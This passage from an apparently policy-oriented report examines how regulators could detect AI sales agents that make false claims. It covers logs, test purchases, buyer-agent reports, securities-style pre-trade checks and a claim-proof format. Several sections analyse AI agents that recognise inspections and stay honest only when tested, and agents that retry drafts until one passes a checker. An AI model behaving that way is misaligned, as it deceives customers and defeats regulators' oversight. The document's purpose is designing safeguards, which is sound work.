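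Privacy is a more serious objection. Customers tell sales agents about illnesses, debts and, in Moffatt's case, a death in the family. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a single AI retail assistant could raise concerns for all four British regulators, so a duty to keep logs would have to satisfy the data protection regulator as well as the CMA. Deleting the customer's half of each conversation would protect privacy but could hide the deception, since "clean, gentle heat" becomes a health claim only in reply to a worried parent. It would be better to remove names and addresses, delete the logs after a fixed period, and let inspectors open only sampled or flagged conversations.

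If a deployer logs every conversation, an agent gains little from recognising tests, because inspectors choose their sample after the conversations have ended. It would gain a lot if the deployer kept logs only during an announced inspection, because it could then be honest only while the inspection lasted. Deployers could also delete awkward conversations or move them to an unrecorded telephone line. Giving every customer a digitally signed copy of their conversation would make deletions easier to expose, but only if the customer kept the copy and somebody compared it with the log.

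### Test purchases by regulators' agents

Regulators could instead send their own agents to pose as customers. Drip pricing, the late addition of compulsory fees that led to the AA's fine, would be the easiest practice to test for. The agents could record when a fee appears at checkout more easily than they could judge whether a sales pitch is misleading.

If a test conversation costs 5 pence in computing, the 2,995 needed to find a falsehood that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations would cost about £150. Testing refunds costs more because the tester has to buy something and return it. If each order loses £5 in postage and other costs, the same number of tests would cost about £15,000 for a single seller. Regulators would probably use smaller samples for refunds and look only for common abuses.

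Test purchases raise few privacy problems because the customers are invented. If testers used real people's accounts to look more convincing, they would need those people's consent and have to protect their shopping histories.

This method is the most vulnerable to an agent that recognises tests. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected a test in its simulated business, and a real seller's agent might do the same if it noticed a new account, a repeated phrase or a customer who never completes a purchase. If the agent recognises a share r of the tests and behaves honestly in all of those, testers see falsehoods at a rate of only q × (1 − r). An agent that lies in 1 in 1,000 conversations but recognises 90% of tests looks like one that lies in 1 in 10,000. Testers would then need about 30,000 conversations instead of 3,000, and no number would be enough if the agent recognised every test.

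Logs would help to expose agents that behave differently when tested. If an agent makes false claims in 1% of its real conversations but in none of 2,995 tests on the same subjects, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The deployer would then have to explain it, and regulators could treat deliberate test detection as a separate offence.

### Reports from buyers' agents

A buying agent receives every claim that a selling agent makes to it and could report suspicious ones automatically. The four regulators have taken a small step in this direction with a form on which consumers can describe their experiences with Muse and other agents. However, consumers have to fill in the form themselves, and it covers the agents they use, not sellers in particular.

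Buying agents could send automatic reports at almost no cost, but the regulator would have to spend a lot to sort them. Suppose the heater company's agent talks to 10,000 buying agents a day and misleads 10 of them. If the buying agents report 80% of the false claims and wrongly report 1% of honest conversations, the regulator receives 8 correct reports and about 100 mistaken ones, so fewer than one in 13 is correct. Competitors could also send invented complaints, as they could on a marketplace.

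Regulators could make better use of the reports by comparing them. If a shop tells one buyer that it accepts returns for 30 days and tells another 14 days for the same product, at least one statement is probably wrong, and software can spot the contradiction without knowing the real policy. This works even when neither buyer suspects anything. Comparing reports would not catch a seller that told every buyer the same lie, such as a false claim that its cotton is organic.

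The reports would show what people buy and perhaps why. A buying agent could send only the seller's statement, the product and the date, and ask its user before adding anything personal. But leaving out the context would make some misleading claims look harmless, as it would with logs.

A selling agent could defeat this system by recognising which buyers send reports. If Muse reported and other buying agents did not, the selling agent could learn to be honest with Muse. That would protect Muse's users, but the seller could still mislead people who shop for themselves.

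## Pre-trade controls in securities markets as a model for checking claims

Logs, test purchases and buyers' reports reveal a false claim after a customer has heard it. Since 2011, a stricter rule has required American stockbrokers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. Under a similar rule, an AI sales agent could not send a message until each factual claim in it matched a record.

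### The Market Access Rule

Investors trade on a stock exchange through a broker that has access to it. By 2010, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks. Traders called this "naked" access, and one estimate put it at 38% of the daily volume in American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 and staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have placed orders worth $720 million.

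The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block an order if:

- it would exceed a preset credit limit for the customer or capital limit for the broker
- its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate another order
- it would break a trading rule, such as a ban on that customer buying a particular share.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It may buy the software from an independent company, but it may not rely on software that its customer built, because the customer would then be policing itself. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The SEC expected the checks to cost 1,375 brokers about $114 million initially, or $83,000 each, though one commenter estimated that suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year.

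### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its order router on 1 August 2012. The router was a program that split orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a series of small mistakes:

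1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server therefore started the old function.

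Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares. It turned 212 customer orders into millions, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million on shares it had never meant to trade. It also paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight had checks at several points before orders reached the router, but no adequate check on the orders leaving it. Software that compared the orders going in with those coming out could have detected that 212 orders had become millions. Knight also had no firm-wide exposure limit that would stop orders automatically. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not stop the router. Staff had to watch a screen that gave no alerts and did not show the limits.

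Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Staff later made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

### What the rule has achieved

Knight's failure is weak evidence of how well such checks work, because Knight didn't have the ones the rule required. Merrill Lynch had checks but set their limits too high to be useful. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Its faulty orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two companies' shares briefly fell by 99%. Merrill paid $12.5 million.

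Brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exempt whole types of order from their checks, or use a vendor's software without understanding how it works. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) puts the fines over the rule's first decade at about $80 million.

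Fines show that brokers broke the rule, but there is no good evidence on how many faulty orders the checks stopped. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found that the SEC, in its own forecast, neither quantified the expected benefits nor discussed whether trading with checks was safer.

The evidence on trading costs is better. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the checks slowed orders down and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Traders who posted prices for others to accept then had more time to update them when news arrived, and trading became cheaper for those who dealt with them. Their *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* reports no such improvement around the same date a year later. It also finds that conditions improved relative to similar Canadian shares,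 which the rule did not cover. A compulsory check therefore need not make a market worse, even one in which some traders react within a thousandth of a second. A customer typing questions to a shop would hardly notice a one-second delay, although one on the telephone might.

### "Waterproof to 30 metres"

Suppose an AI merchant sells watches, and a customer asks whether one of them is suitable for swimming. The agent drafts the reply "Yes, it's waterproof to 30 metres." A check before sending could work like this:

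1. **Extraction.** A language model lists the claims in the draft. One is a figure for this model of watch, 30 metres. Another is that the customer can swim with it, which the draft implies by answering "yes".
2. **Lookup.** Ordinary software finds the record for that exact model. It contains a test report, in which the watch stayed dry under the pressure of 30 metres of still water, and a manual that warns against swimming.
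3. **Decision.** The figure matches the test report, but the claim about swimming contradicts the manual. The software holds the message and tells the agent why.
4. **Rewriting.** The agent drafts "It passed a pressure test equivalent to 30 metres, but the maker advises against swimming with it." The software checks this draft too, because a rewrite can contain new errors.

The same draft would lead to different decisions with different records.

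| What the record contains | Decision |
|---|---|
| A test showing that the watch is safe for swimming and diving to 30 metres | Send |
| A 30-metre pressure test and a warning against swimming | Rewrite to include the warning |
| A 10-metre rating that covers swimming | Rewrite with the correct figure |
| A 30-metre test of a different model | Block |
| Nothing about water | Block, and tell the customer that the shop has no information |

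The record could be the kind of evidence file that the American substantiation rule would require. If the agent's drafts keep failing, the shop could use approved sentences instead.

Extracting claims is probably the weakest step. When AI judges disagreed about emails in Vending-Bench Arena, the usual reason was that one had overlooked a claim, and the comparison with the records was rarely the cause. Repeated attempts make this weakness worse. If each unsupported draft has a 5% chance of passing the check, an agent has about a 10% chance of getting one through in two attempts and about a 40% chance in ten. The shop should therefore limit the number of attempts and, when the agent reaches the limit, send an approved sentence or pass the customer to a person.

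Knight's experience suggests further precautions. The shop needs to check the final message, just as Knight needed to check what left its router. If the share of messages blocked suddenly jumps from the usual 2% to 20%, the software should take the agent offline without waiting for staff to read an email. A shop that runs its agent in several places, such as its website and a marketplace, should also confirm that every copy has the same update.

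### Pramana

If the check runs inside the seller's systems, the buyer has to trust that it happened. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes attaching the proof to each claim in a standard format that other companies' software can read. It sorts claims into four types by what supports them.

| Type | An example for the watch | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "It withstood the pressure at 30 metres." | Fetch the test record and compare the figures |
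| Citation | "The manual warns against swimming." | Fetch the manual and look for the quoted words |
| Inference | "It will survive a rain shower." | Repeat the reasoning from the stated facts |
| Analogy | "It is as tough as our diving watch." | Recalculate how similar the two are |

Each claim comes with its source, a timestamp and the identity of whoever made the claim. The check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". A digital fingerprint of the source shows whether anyone has altered it since the claim was made. For measurements and citations, checking the same claim against the same source always gives the same result. Checking inferences and analogies may require a language model, whose answer can change from one run to the next.

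Kadaboina demonstrated that the record-keeping is consistent. A program checked all 38,563 possible states of three small models of the system and found no violations of the system's rules, including the rule that users see only verified claims. A working version of the software passed 84 tests. It also produced the records for an invented insurance decision, using stand-ins for the real databases.

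The paper also tests the main alternative, in which language models judge other models' work. Three Claude models, voting by majority, rejected 5% of the supposedly correct programs in one collection and 42% in another. Some of the rejected programs had real faults, so it is hard to measure how often such judges are wrong. Kadaboina acknowledges that this experiment does not validate Pramana.

The case for Pramana itself is mostly an argument that regulators increasingly want a record of each automated decision that an auditor can recheck, and that a shared format would provide one. This is plausible, but Kadaboina did not test whether the format reduces false claims or whether buyers would use it. The format also has a gap, because an analogy can count as verified if the software calculated any similarity score, however low. Kadaboina advises regulated businesses to require a recorded score.

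Pramana also cannot stop a seller from inventing the source. A fingerprint can prove that a test report has not changed since the agent cited it, but the report may have been false from the start.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A stock order has set fields, such as the share, quantity and price, and the market supplies a current price for comparison. Even so, Merrill Lynch set meaningless limits. A sales message is harder to check because software must first interpret it, and there is often no record to check it against. The watch shop may not know whether the strap irritates skin or whether the factory treated its workers well. A strict check would block every claim about these subjects, including true and useful ones, but a lenient check would allow many of the claims that buyers are least able to verify.

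True statements can also mislead in combination. Suppose the agent says that the watch passed a 30-metre test and, three messages later, that many customers take it on diving holidays. Both statements could be true even if those customers don't wear the watch while diving. The Market Access Rule handles a similar problem by limiting the total value of a customer's orders as well as checking each one. Software can easily calculate that total, but a person or a language model would have to read the whole conversation to judge the impression it gives, and their judgement would be less reliable than a database lookup.

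Another difference is that the seller keeps the record. If a manager falsely enters "100 metres" in the product database, the check will approve every message that repeats the figure. Reports published directly by an independent laboratory would be harder to fake, but they would not cover private facts such as whether the shop has sent a refund.

Brokers also have more reason than sellers to want a working check, because faulty orders can lose a broker money, while a seller usually makes money when its agent exaggerates. Knight's faulty orders cost it about 38 times as much as the SEC's penalty, so it would have gained from preventing them even without the SEC.

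### Who would own the check

The SEC put brokers in charge of pre-trade controls because they are responsible for every order under their identifier. In online commerce, the closest equivalent to the broker is the marketplace. Merchants' listings and messages pass through its systems, so it can check them before delivery, and it can prevent merchants from changing the settings of those checks.

But a marketplace earns more when its merchants sell more, and a strict one could lose merchants to a lax rival. The SEC saw the same danger among brokers. Some had refused to offer naked access because of the risks, and the SEC warned that competition could force them to offer it unless a rule barred all brokers from doing so. A rule for selling agents would likewise have to cover all marketplaces at once.

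Even under a common rule, a marketplace could weaken its check in less obvious ways, as Merrill did with its limits. For example, it might ignore implied claims or let staff release blocked messages whenever a merchant complained. FINRA recommends that brokers record the reason for releasing a held order and have a supervisor review it, and marketplaces could do the same. A regulator could run the same 500 true and 500 false test messages through every marketplace's check and publish how many of each kind each check blocked.

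Those results would also make executives' certificates more meaningful. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still counted it as a violation. If a certificate had to state the share of false test messages blocked, executives would find it harder to sign without examining the system.

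When a shop sells on its own website, there is no marketplace to run the check. If the shop ran it, it would be policing itself, which the SEC refused to let brokers' customers do. An independent company could run it instead, with the same safeguards against leniency as an honesty-score tester. The customer's buying agent also has no reason to weaken the check. If sellers attached their evidence in a format like Pramana's, the buying agent could repeat the lookup before paying, though it would still depend on the seller for any record that nobody else holds.
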